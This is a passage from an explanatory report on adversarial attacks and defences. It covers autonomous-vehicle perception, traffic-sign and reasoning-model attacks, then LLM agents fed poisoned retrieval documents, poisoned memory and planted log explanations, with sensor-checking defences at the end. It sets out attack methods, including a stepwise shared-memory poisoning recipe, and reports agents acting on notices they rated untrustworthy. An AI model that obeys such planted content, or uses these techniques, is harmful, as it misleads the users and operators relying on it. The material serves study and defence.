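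Cao and colleagues' tracking system followed a real vehicle moving at 5 km/h and removed 90% of the target's lidar points with a success rate of 92.7%. In separate tests, the attack reduced detection in three camera-lidar fusion models by 43 to 76%, even though the camera images were genuine. The attack caused collisions with a pedestrian at a crossing and with a stopped vehicle only in a simulator, under what they call an ideal setting. A car at walking pace gives the attacker much more time to aim than one at 50 km/h and can also stop in a much shorter distance.

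An attacker who alters only a few frames can achieve more by moving a detection than by hiding it. In a track hijack, the attacker shifts an object's detected outline so that the tracker learns a false direction of travel. Once the predicted position is far enough from the real object, correct detections no longer match the track. The attacks on Apollo's localisation turned correct lidar positions into outliers in the same way. On recorded driving video, Jia and colleagues achieved a success rate of nearly 100% by attacking three frames on average. Attacks that targeted only detection reached 25% at most.

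*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack on a later stage, when the car predicts where other road users will go. The attacker places objects at chosen locations to disturb the victim's lidar data, which makes the victim predict the wrong path for a nearby road user. The researchers looked for locations that would work at different speeds, and tested the attack on a public dataset and a purpose-built test car. They say the wrong prediction could lead to dangerous driving.

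### Attacks that succeed at the wrong distance

Researchers disagree about how often such errors end in a crash. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers for *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* and argue that a weakness in perception rarely stays isolated, because planning and control use perception's output with little human oversight. Wang and colleagues tested that assumption in 2023 and got a very different result.

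Wang and colleagues studied printed patterns that prevent a detector from recognising a stop sign. Earlier papers had judged these patterns by the share of frames in which the sign went undetected. The team printed full-size signs with the patterns, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors recognised them at each distance. They then applied those rates to a simulated car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and OpenPilot's speed control.

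The most effective pattern hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over all distances. Yet in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, no pattern made the car cross the stop line. The reason is clearest at 35 mph (56 km/h), when the car needs about 20 metres to stop. The table shows one attack's results before and after Wang and colleagues redesigned it.

| Distance from the sign | Frames in which the original hid the sign | Frames in which the redesign hid it |
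|---|---|---|
| 30–35 m | 96.1% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 51.6% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 11.8% | 93.4% |
| 15–20 m | 0.3% | 47.2% |
| **Runs in which the car crossed the stop line** | **0%** | **100%** |

The original attack worked best while the car was still far away, but the detector recognised the sign often enough before the car had to brake for the tracker to start a track. The redesigned attack targeted distances just beyond the braking distance and the sizes at which a sign appears during a real approach. It raised the rate of stop-line violations by about 70 percentage points, averaged over the attacks and speeds tested. At 25 mph, when the car can wait until it is about 10 metres away before braking, the redesigned attack succeeded in only one run in ten, and only after a further adjustment.

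The original attack's failures also depended on the car braking hard, at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², the car needs about 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and at that distance the original attack hid the sign in every frame. With this gentler braking, the attack made the car cross the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's.

Pedestrians were also less protected than stop signs. A printed T-shirt from an earlier study caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs unchanged, and in 82% after a redesign. A success rate averaged over all distances can overstate or understate the danger, because it doesn't show whether the object is hidden when the car has to start braking.

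The simulation could make the car look safer than it is, because it hid the sign in random frames. On a real road, the light and viewing angle change slowly, so missed frames probably come in runs. Longer runs would delete a track more often, even at the same average miss rate.

### Road signs and commercial cars

Researchers have also tested these printed patterns on cars that people can buy. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* presented the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign recogniser in 2019, under real driving conditions. But Wang, Xie and colleagues found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) that success against one car is weak evidence that an attack will work on others.

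The researchers tested three published attacks on four recent car models from leading US brands. The attacker could not inspect the cars' software, so the researchers designed the patterns using publicly available detectors and relied on the patterns working on the cars too. They tried 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, testing each in three drives at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunny weather.

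Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car model, worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks transferred between detectors. One of the attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but failed against all four models here.

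Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may be a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Ordinary trackers typically drop an object within three seconds.

This memory makes signs harder to hide and false signs easier to plant. Suppose a car makes ten independent attempts to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding each time. The attack must succeed all ten times to hide the sign, which has a 35% chance of happening. It needs to succeed only once to make a false sign appear, which is almost certain. If the chance of success each time is 50%, the attack has a 0.1% chance of hiding a sign and a 99.9% chance of planting a false one. When Wang and colleagues allowed for this memory, the success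 rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported range of about 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less.

A false sign can also make the system miss a danger, for instance by showing a higher speed limit than the real one. The system then keeps the attacker's error in memory, just as a tracker keeps a false track.

The results for individual cars don't fully fit the explanation. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks, while the car fooled by the two successful attacks did remember them. Differences between the cars' detectors must matter as well, and four cars are too few to separate the causes. The tests also measured only whether the car displayed the sign, not whether a car that failed to display it would have driven through a junction.

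### Tests of the whole driving system

Later work partly supports both sides. Zhang and colleagues share the critics' doubts about attacks on single components. But they also identified 12 overlooked ways to attack a vehicle through the connections between its modules, based on a detailed analysis of 121 papers, and tested several in proof-of-concept experiments. The earlier attack on OpenPilot, which also took the whole system into account, usually succeeded in simulation even when a driver and emergency braking could intervene.

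The survey by Zhang and colleagues leaves out end-to-end models, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions. These models may have no separate tracker to discard a brief error. *AD²* (2026) tests three existing camera attacks on two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a simulator where each driving command changes what the car encounters next.

It measures the effect with a driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of its route, hits a pedestrian and runs a red light scores 80 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 28. Missed dangers and false alarms both lower the score. A car that stops halfway because of a phantom obstacle scores 50, and so does one that completes the route after hitting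 a pedestrian. Identifying which error the attack caused therefore requires a separate count of collisions.

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe a move by some manufacturers towards cars that rely on cameras alone, with Tesla as the leading example. Such a car is immune to false lidar points because it has no lidar. But it has to infer distances from images, and it cannot detect a false distance by checking it against lidar or radar.

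### Driving models that explain themselves

A newer type of end-to-end model writes down its reasoning before it chooses a path, such as the need to slow down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, attacked two such models from NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. The models receive camera images and a short text instruction. The researchers corrupted only the text, by changing capitalisation, scrambling words or altering characters.

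The researchers tested the models on recorded drives and in a driving simulator. The model's choices affected the next image only in the simulator. On the recorded drives, the attacker could try many corruptions and keep the best one, but in the simulator each step used a single random corruption.

| Successful attacks | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Path, recorded drives | 33.6% | 11.5% |
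| Path, simulator | 72.0% | 48.0% |
| Meaning of the reasoning, recorded drives | 76–89% | 42–63% |
| Meaning of the reasoning, simulator | 48–62% | 40–44% |

An attack counted as successful if it changed the path or the reasoning by more than a set amount, which is much less serious than a crash. Attacks on the path succeeded more often in the simulator, although the attacker had fewer attempts, probably because each small deviation changes the next image, so errors build up. But the two tests used different recordings and measured deviation differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

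The effect on safety was smaller and less consistent. On the recorded drives, successful attacks on the older model's path raised its predicted collision rate by 5.8 percentage points, to 15.6%. Successful attacks on its reasoning lowered the rate slightly. Several attacks on the newer model's reasoning made collisions more likely.

The car's written reasoning was generally only weakly linked to its path. Large changes in the reasoning often left the path almost unchanged, and the path sometimes changed a lot while the reasoning stayed much the same. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the car will drive sensibly, and a safety monitor that checked only the text would miss some dangerous paths.

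Corrupted text can also delay the system directly. In 24.8% of the recorded cases with the older model and 10.2% with the newer one, the attacker found a corruption that made the reasoning much longer. The model's delay in producing a path grew in proportion to the length of its reasoning. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels two metres in each extra tenth of a second.

Malicious instructions had little effect on either model when the text was clean, so garbled wording was more effective than harmful content. A filter that corrected spelling, capitals and spacing reduced the attacks' overall success rate against the older model's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%, with almost no added delay. The filter does not protect against altered camera images, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

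## AI agents and analysts that rely on documents, logs and memory

The driving models described above changed course when an attacker garbled a short text instruction. Agents built on large language models receive almost all their input as text, which gives an attacker many more places to put false information. At each step, the model processes one long text, called its context, and produces either an answer or a call to a tool, such as a search, a database query or a command on a server. The tool's output is added to the context for the next step.

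The context usually also contains the user's request, retrieved documents and notes from earlier sessions. A vehicle stores its position and speed as explicit numbers, but an agent's estimate of its situation is what the model infers from its context, so one false sentence can change it immediately. The closest equivalent of a residual is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's wording is under a language model, but a well-written lie has normal perplexity.

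Many agents find documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software converts the question and every stored document into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It then retrieves the *k* documents whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's context. Closeness measures relevance, not truth, so a false document on the right subject can rank above an accurate one.

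Long-term memory adds a loop, which Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write as two steps:

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

Before session *t*, the retrieval method *ρ* selects notes *c* from the memory *M* to match the user's request *x*. After the session, the update *U* adds material from its record *τ* to the memory. A wrong conclusion from one session can therefore be retrieved as evidence in the next, much as a filter's wrong estimate affects its next prediction.

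### False evidence and planted instructions

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. An attacker could send an email telling the agent to ignore its job and transfer money to a certain account, but this works only if the agent obeys a stranger. The attacker could instead send a false notice that a supplier has changed banks. This works if the agent does its job properly, because the user wants it to pay suppliers at their current bank.

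The false notice is therefore input coercion, and it needs a different defence from the email. A filter can look for text that gives the agent orders, but to catch the notice it would need a record of which bank the supplier really uses.

Asking a model to rate a notice's credibility reduces harmful actions but does not reliably prevent them. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices about payments, login details and practical arrangements. Each model rated a notice's credibility and then received a user's request to act on it. Even after rating a notice untrustworthy, the models took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Without the rating step, the rate of harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average.

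A simple warning reduced harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate requests the model completed from 89% to 48%. The users in these tests had asked for the action, so the results may not apply to an agent that decides for itself whether something is wrong. They do show that an agent can express doubt without acting on it.

### Poisoned document collections

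*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions for a false document to succeed. The retriever must rank it among the top *k* for the question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. These conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question would rank high but contain no answer. The researchers therefore wrote each document in two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to make the false claim, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI.

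In a study by Zou and colleagues, the attacker could not read the document collection or query the model. Even so, adding five texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones produced the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions in one dataset. Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection, but the share hardly matters because only retrieved texts reach the model. If a system retrieves five texts, the attacker's five can fill every place. The researchers also tested two defences, rewording the questions and screening texts by perplexity, and neither was enough.

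*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that this attack works only if the false texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. This is probably easier to achieve for a developing event, which few accurate documents cover yet, than for a well-known fact.

Later attacks try to succeed with one document. The attack in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the false claim as an update. The attacker states the accepted answer, invents events that overturned it, and names several institutions that supposedly support the new one. In the paper's example, the attacker writes that cast lists credited Greg Wise as Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but that newly catalogued contracts corrected the role to Hugh Grant. If the agent also retrieves an accurate cast list, the false document already contains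 an explanation for the disagreement.

The attack succeeded in 61% to 91% of cases across three sets of 100 questions and four language models. The collections in the main tests were small. The highest success rates, 86% to 91%, came from collections that held the 100 false documents and only 115 to 127 genuine passages. In a collection with 9,139 genuine passages, the rate was 61% to 63%, although the questions were also different. None of the models had more than about 8 billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues tested no defences.

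Fabricated evidence can also change a model's advice. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), it changed 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's suggestions. Five rounds of reviewing and rewriting the evidence raised models' belief scores for real-world misinformation by an average of 87.3%. A single well-refined piece of evidence could shift a model's beliefs.

### Poisoned memory

A corrupted entry in an agent's memory can affect sessions long after an attacker plants it. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted records in the memories or knowledge bases of agents that drove a car, answered questions and handled patient records. Each record paired a trigger phrase with an example of a harmful action, such as a sudden stop. They searched for a phrase that would place any request containing it in a separate region of the vector space, close to the planted records. Requests with the phrase then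 retrieved those records, while other requests worked almost normally. The attack resembles a training-data backdoor but doesn't require retraining the model.

The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80% for this attack, but its introduction reports that the agents retrieved planted records 82% of the time and that the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time. The attacker needs to write to the agent's memory and get the trigger phrase into a later request, and an outsider may not be able to do either.

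Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. Their attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. Suppose this user wants the agent to confuse patient A with patient B:

1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that A's data are now stored under B.
2. The agent repeats the remark in its reasoning and saves the exchange as an example for later.
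3. The attacker asks similar questions with shorter and shorter remarks, until the agent supplies the false step without one.
4. A doctor asks for A's prescription. The agent retrieves the saved examples and looks up B's prescription instead.

On average, the attacker placed malicious records successfully 98.2% of the time and produced the intended false reasoning 76.8% of the time. As in the "boiling frog" attack on network detectors, each step builds on material the system has already accepted. Giving each user a separate memory would block this route unless the attacker took over the victim's account.

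Yang and colleagues inserted text into a single tool output during the first task in a series and did not interfere again. They tested an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, with five memory systems on 93 series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. The range rose to 30% to 71% after another model had optimised the wording of the inserted text.

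When the agent retrieves the planted text and acts on it, it may also repeat the text in its saved record of the session. A later session can then retrieve several notes that agree but all come from the same source. Yang and colleagues suggest that such repetition can make the attacker's instruction look like an established requirement.

The attack was weaker when the memory already held a longer genuine history. In tests that mixed task types and began with about 50 harmless conversation sessions in memory, the optimised attack affected 0% to 45% of runs. All these experiments used planted instructions, so they give only indirect evidence of how long a false fact would survive in memory.

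### Manipulated logs

Telemetry is the data a computer system records about its own operation, such as logs, performance measurements and traces of individual requests. Companies increasingly use AI agents to read it, diagnose faults and repair them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as an observation channel that an adversary can write to. For example, a website that can't process a request may copy part of it into an error log, so an outsider can put their own words into the log without breaking into the system.

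*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack that uses this weakness to mislead agents that manage computer systems. The attacker sends requests that cause errors and contain a plausible but false explanation for them and a matching repair. The errors set off an alert, which activates the agent. The agent gathers telemetry, finds the planted explanation and recommends the attacker's repair, such as returning to an old software version with a known security flaw.

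Pasquini and colleagues tested three applications, two agent designs, two language models and three harmful repairs, running each combination five times. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials, with rates of 84% against GPT-4.1 and 96% against the older GPT-4o. Both models are now well behind the leading ones, so these rates may overstate the danger to a current agent.

The researchers then replaced the false explanations with ten standard planted instructions and tried each three times in the setting that had been easiest for the attacker, but none worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 54% of these trials and ignored it in most of the others. This is strong evidence that a plausible false explanation can mislead an agent that resists a crude instruction. But the memory experiments showed that more carefully written instructions can still work.

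Some agents made the false diagnosis more convincing. One added the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied. An engineer who checked that detail would have found it correct and might then have trusted the rest of the diagnosis.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a filter that cleans telemetry before the agent reads it. It relies on logs having a fixed structure and on text from users rarely being needed to diagnose a fault. The filter blocked their attacks without reducing the agents' normal performance. It would offer much less protection against an attacker who controlled the software that writes the logs.

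The attacks on documents, memory and logs require different amounts of continuing effort:

| Attack | Entries the attacker needs | Does the effect build up? |
|---|---|---|
| Several false documents | Five per question in the main test | No, but they must outnumber the accurate texts retrieved |
| A false update | One document per question | No |
| Memory records with a trigger | A few, plus the trigger in a later request | No |
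| Memory poisoned through queries | A series of queries | Yes, each query builds on earlier ones |
| A poisoned tool output | One | It can, as the agent saves new copies |
| False explanations in logs | One may be enough if the agent reads it, but the attacker plants many | No |

### An outage that the logs explain away

The telemetry experiments led agents to make harmful repairs rather than overlook a failure. The following invented case shows how false explanations could also stop an agent from acting.

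At 14:00, a faulty update makes an online shop's search program start writing 1 gigabyte (GB) a minute to a disk with 100 GB free. The disk will be full at 15:40, and the shop will stop taking orders. An agent monitoring the system could repair the update in 60 minutes, add storage in 30, or switch off search in 5, so the last safe moment to begin is 15:35.

The agent starts by estimating a 10% chance of a serious failure, or odds of 1 to 9. Each new symptom is three times as likely in a serious failure as in normal operation, so each one triples the odds. The agent acts when its estimate exceeds 60%. For each symptom, the attacker plants a log entry that makes the symptom seem equally likely in normal operation, so the odds stay at 1 to 9.

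| Time | Symptom | Planted explanation | Estimate with honest logs | Estimate with planted entries | Actions still in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | The disk fills unusually fast | Temporary files from an early backup | 25% | 10% | Repair, add storage, switch off search |
| 14:35 | Searches are slow | Routine rebuilding of the search index | 50% | 10% | Repair, add storage, switch off search |
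| 15:00 | Some orders fail | Maintenance at the payment company | 75% | 10% | Add storage, switch off search |
| 15:25 | Disk space runs low | The backup will delete its files at 15:45 | 90% | 10% | Switch off search |
| 15:40 | The shop stops taking orders | None needed | – | – | None |

Without the planted log entries, the agent would act at 15:00, with 10 minutes left to start adding storage. The entries keep it from ever acting, although every measurement it receives is correct. Each explanation only has to be convincing enough for the agent to close one alert. If the agent also saved a note at 14:10 that a backup was filling the disk, the entry at 15:25 would match the note in its memory.

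The explanations are much less convincing together. If each harmless event had a one-in-ten chance of occurring during those 75 minutes, independently of the others, all four would occur in only about one in 10,000 such periods. An agent that handles each alert separately would not notice this coincidence.

The agent can also use the disk measurements to calculate when the disk will be full, without knowing what is filling it. At 14:10, 90 GB are free and free space is shrinking by 1 GB a minute, so the disk will be full at 15:40. At 15:25, the agent could work out that the promised deletion would come five minutes too late, and it would still have 10 minutes to begin switching off search.

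This attack would be harder than the one Pasquini and colleagues tested, because the attacker would have to cause the fault or know about it, and time each entry to match a symptom. But the agents in their experiments often accepted explanations from visibly malformed log entries, so the entries might not have to look perfect.

### Military and intelligence analysis

Planted articles could also mislead an intelligence analyst watching for an attack. Suppose an AI system summarises reports of fuel deliveries, cancelled leave and troops moving towards a border. The planted articles attribute the deliveries to a price change, the cancelled leave to a staffing shortage and the troop movements to an annual exercise. The system could list every warning sign and still report that nothing unusual was happening.

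*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, contrasts such poisoning with propaganda, which has to reach and persuade people. A poisoned source can mislead an analyst who sees only an AI system's summary or recommendation based on it. Checking the summary may not help if the analyst consults the same source. For example, people and AI systems both use Wikipedia, so a false entry could mislead both and make them appear to confirm each other.

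Hershkovitz describes several ways poisoning could hide a threat. Corrupted training data could make a system miss enemy forces, and false threat reports could create blind spots in cyber defence. A poisoned satellite-image classifier might go unchecked for months because its reports are hard to verify. Poisoned public-health data could raise a false alarm or conceal a real outbreak. Hershkovitz also warns that suspicion alone may lead leaders to delay decisions or stop using an accurate system.

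These military and public-health harms are scenarios, and the memorandum's four named cases give them only limited support:

- In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay rapidly changed its behaviour through their conversations with it.
- Work on Wikipedia and LAION, a collection of images and captions, demonstrated how small changes could enter training data.
- The Russian-linked Pravda network placed manipulated content in open sources, including Wikipedia.
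- A 2018 research study of the blood-thinning drug warfarin showed that small changes to the data could distort a model's dosing recommendations.

None of these cases shows an AI adviser missing a developing threat. The Pravda case comes closest because it involves a state-linked campaign. That campaign is known to have planted content, but Hershkovitz says only that AI systems may later learn from it or retrieve it. Some of the memorandum's technical evidence, such as the stop-sign stickers mentioned earlier, concerns evasion, not poisoning.

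The memorandum includes no such case, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because governments often keep intelligence failures secret and Hershkovitz expects a poisoned system's errors to look like a normal decline in accuracy. He recommends exercises in which analysts and decision-makers work with plausible but unreliable AI outputs. These exercises could measure how often and how quickly people notice a false reassurance, without waiting for a real attack.

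## Checking a data feed against independent evidence

An attacker can mislead an alarm that compares each reading with a prediction from earlier readings in the same feed. A defender therefore needs independent evidence, such as proof of who sent the data, a second sensor, the laws of motion, the system's response to a secret signal, or a protected record of what normal data looked like in the past. Each of these stops only some attackers.

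### Proving who sent the data

On 24 July 2025 Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, started a service that makes its signals harder to imitate. Each satellite broadcasts a navigation message with its position and the time. The service, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), adds a short code calculated from the message with a secret key, which the system reveals only later. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that the receiver stores the message and the code, waits for the key, then calculates the code itself and compares the two. A forger would have to produce the right code before the key became public.

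Every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 needs a smart tachograph (a device that records driving times) with OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). The Service Centre also acknowledges that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing.

A receiver's calculated position depends on when each message arrives as well as on what it contains. On the straight road described earlier, the signals from A and B take 4 and 6 microseconds to reach the receiver. If an attacker replaces A's signal with a copy that arrives 2 microseconds late, both times become 6 microseconds and the receiver calculates that it is 1,500 metres from A instead of 1,200. The copied message is genuine, so its code is correct. *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022) describes such an attack on authenticated satellite signals. *Practical Spoofing Attacks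 against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) reports that researchers have demonstrated a replay against a receiver with OSNMA.

Galileo's next service, the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), is meant to close this gap. A receiver measures a signal's travel time by lining up a rapidly changing code in the signal with its own copy. If the code is public, an attacker can generate it with any timing, so SAS encrypts the code on one of Galileo's signals. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that receivers get locked pieces of the code over the internet and unlock them with OSNMA keys released later. A receiver can therefore record the signal, wait for the key and work out when the genuine code arrived.

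Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is not yet operational. On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to calculate their positions. EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) describes the result as the first civil satellite position with both the message and the ranging authenticated. Validation and accreditation will follow in 2027, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*.

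The European Space Agency (ESA) expects the two services together to defeat "a wide range" of spoofing attacks, but not all of them. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* describes meaconing, in which an attacker captures real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them nearby. A rebroadcast of the whole signal would still contain the genuine encrypted code. The receiver would then compute the position of the attacker's antenna, and only other evidence, such as an accurate independent clock, could reveal the delay added by the rebroadcast. With both services, the receiver can also verify a position only after the key arrives, so a vehicle that uses each position immediately acts on unverified data.

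A signature on a sensor's data, like one on a roadside warning, doesn't prove that the data is true. It protects a lidar scan against tampering on the vehicle's network, but the lidar would also sign false points created by an attacker's laser.

### Outvoting a false sensor

A second sensor can reveal that something is wrong, but it takes more to find out which one is lying. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014), in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how many corrupted sensors a linear system can tolerate. If the attacker corrupts *q* of *p* sensors and the defender doesn't know which, the defender can be sure of recovering the true state only if

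*q* < *p*/2

Suppose four sensors measure the distance to a truck. Two report 40 metres and two report 70. Either pair could be correct, and collecting more readings doesn't help if the attacker keeps the false pair consistent.

If an attacker controls one of three sensors, the median reading stays between those of the other two, whatever the false sensor reports. For example, if the other two sensors report 39.8 and 40.1 metres and the false one reports 70, the median is 40.1. The attacker can still choose which end of that range the system uses, but this makes little difference if the other two sensors are accurate.

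To correct false readings, a defender needs fewer than half of the sensors to be corrupted, but that may not be enough when the sensors measure different things. The full requirement is that, if *q* sensors are corrupted, the remaining sensors still determine the state after the defender removes any 2*q* of them. The earlier power-grid example, with three meters and two variables, fails this test because removing two meters leaves only one, which can't determine two variables. When the attacker falsified one meter, the residuals showed that something was wrong, but an error of 3 in any one of the meters would explain the readings equally well, so the defender could detect the false reading but not correct it.

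The theorem depends on the number of corrupted sensors, and a single attack can corrupt several at once. Suppose a ship compares positions from a GPS receiver, a Galileo receiver and a radar that measures the distance to a known coastline. The table shows how far east of the true position each one places the ship.

| Attack | GPS | Galileo | Radar | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 km | 0 km | 0.1 km | 0 km |
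| False GPS signals | 5 km | 0 km | 0.1 km | 0.1 km |
| False GPS and Galileo signals | 5 km | 5 km | 0.1 km | 5 km |

In the last row, the vote rejects the only uncorrupted sensor. Adding two more satellite receivers would make the false majority four to one. The protection from voting therefore depends on the number of separate weaknesses, which is often smaller than the number of sensors. Three lidars from different manufacturers may all respond to the same laser light, and two detectors may have learned from the same poisoned data.

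Signals that were never meant for navigation can provide further independent evidence. Kassas, in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, reports that his laboratory used mobile-phone masts to locate drones to within a metre, ground vehicles with almost lane-level accuracy, and aircraft to within metres. It also achieved metre-level accuracy with signals from Starlink's communication satellites. These are Kassas's own results for a method he developed. Almost lane-level accuracy would be too coarse to keep a car in its lane, but it would easily reveal a jump of several kilometres like those in the *Antonia*'s track. An attacker who could imitate both the navigation and communication signals would still go undetected.

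### Testing readings against motion

Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always has because its states follow physical laws. For example, a car can't move sideways without turning its wheels, and a drone that tilts will accelerate. A detector can use such relationships to check readings without an extra sensor for each one.

| | SAVIOR | Lane-based check (LD3) | PhyScout |
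|---|---|---|---|
| Compares | Readings with a model of the vehicle's motion | The fused position with lane lines in the camera image | The vehicle's estimates with the movement of points in the camera image |
| Main tests | A real drone and a small-scale car | 562 attacks calculated from four recorded drives | A simulator and a small indoor robot |
| Attacks detected | Curves, no single rate | 100% | 100% of the indoor trials |
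| False alarms | Curves, no single rate | 0% | 0% of the indoor trials |

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) uses standard equations of motion to predict the sensor readings of drones and cars, then applies a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test to the differences between the predicted and actual readings. It detected more attacks than an earlier detector that used a simpler linear model and a fixed time window, found them sooner and raised fewer false alarms. An attacker who tampered as much as possible without causing an alarm could still move the drone off its path, but less than under the earlier detector.

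The same approach worked badly for full-size cars. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested SAVIOR on position errors produced by FusionRipper and found that it did only slightly better than random guessing. The researchers suspect that driving is harder to model. The detector also has to notice errors of 1 to 2 metres, whereas attacks on small drones aim for 5 to 10 metres.

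The LD3 method uses evidence more closely related to the harm. It calculates the car's distance from the middle of its lane twice, once from the fused position and a stored map, and once from the lane lines that the camera detects. Without an attack, the two results always agreed to within 0.6 metres. During an attack, the false position makes the car leave the middle of its lane, while the camera still shows where the lane lines really are. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) of the difference raised the alarm, on average, before the error reached half a metre.

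The perfect scores show that some threshold separated attacks from normal driving on these four drives, which is weaker evidence than a test on new roads with a threshold fixed in advance. Shen and colleagues also tested LD3 on a real vehicle in a car park at 2 and 4 metres per second, inserting the false positions in software. LD3 detected the attack and stopped the vehicle within 0.1 metres of the lane's centre. Without LD3, the researchers had to press an emergency button to keep the vehicle from hitting the kerb.

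On one motorway recording, over 75% of the attacks still pushed the car far enough to leave the road when it only braked after the alarm, because it was still steering by the false position. LD3 therefore corrects the position during the stop. It combines the fused position with the camera's and gives less weight to whichever is doing more to push the car out of its lane. With this correction, none of the 562 attacks took the car off the road, though four (0.7%) briefly pushed it over a lane line.

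An attacker who misleads the camera and corrupts the position estimate at the same time could bypass LD3. Shen and colleagues consider this difficult because known attacks on lane detection use patterns placed on the road beforehand, and FusionRipper's attacker can't predict where the position estimate will start to drift. Zhang and colleagues weakened this argument by showing that timing the attack to the car's movement makes its course more predictable. LD3 also needs visible lane lines, although only 0.8% of the attack attempts analysed reached their goal on stretches without them.

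*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to more kinds of attack. It picks out corners and edges in the camera image and uses successive frames to estimate where they are in three dimensions. It then calculates where they should appear in the next frame if the vehicle's estimates are true, and compares this with where they actually appear. If the vehicle's satellite position shifts sideways but the buildings in the image don't, the mismatch shows that the position is false. If a car disappears from the list of detected objects while its corners and edges keep moving as before, the detector has probably missed it.

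In the simulator, PhyScout recognised an attack in about 55 to 75 milliseconds. The Apollo driving software took 208 milliseconds to turn a false perception into a command, so the warning could arrive before the vehicle acted. But the tests favoured the detector. The simulated drift moved the position about 2 metres in ten frames, while the false positions in the LD3 simulation took ten seconds to reach 2 metres. A slower drift would produce a smaller mismatch between frames, and Xu and colleagues didn't report testing one. The real trials used printed stop signs and a robot travelling at 1 metre per second.

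PhyScout gets all its evidence from one camera, so darkness or heavy fog could disable the system. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who alter many parts of the image at once, because they assume people would notice. In one test on a stationary scene, disrupting the calculation required moving more than 62% of the points. But an attacker who could rewrite the camera's frames in software, as in the attack on OpenPilot, could move as many points as they liked.

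### An earlier alarm for slow drift

A physical check can also look for a trend. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, propose a measure for drones whose sensors or timing slowly deteriorate under attack. A program outside the autopilot receives the drone's reported state and the commands to its motors. It predicts the next state with a simple model of flight and measures the difference *D* from the next reported state. The measure, called stability drift, is the average of *D* over a short sliding window. It triggers a warning when it exceeds

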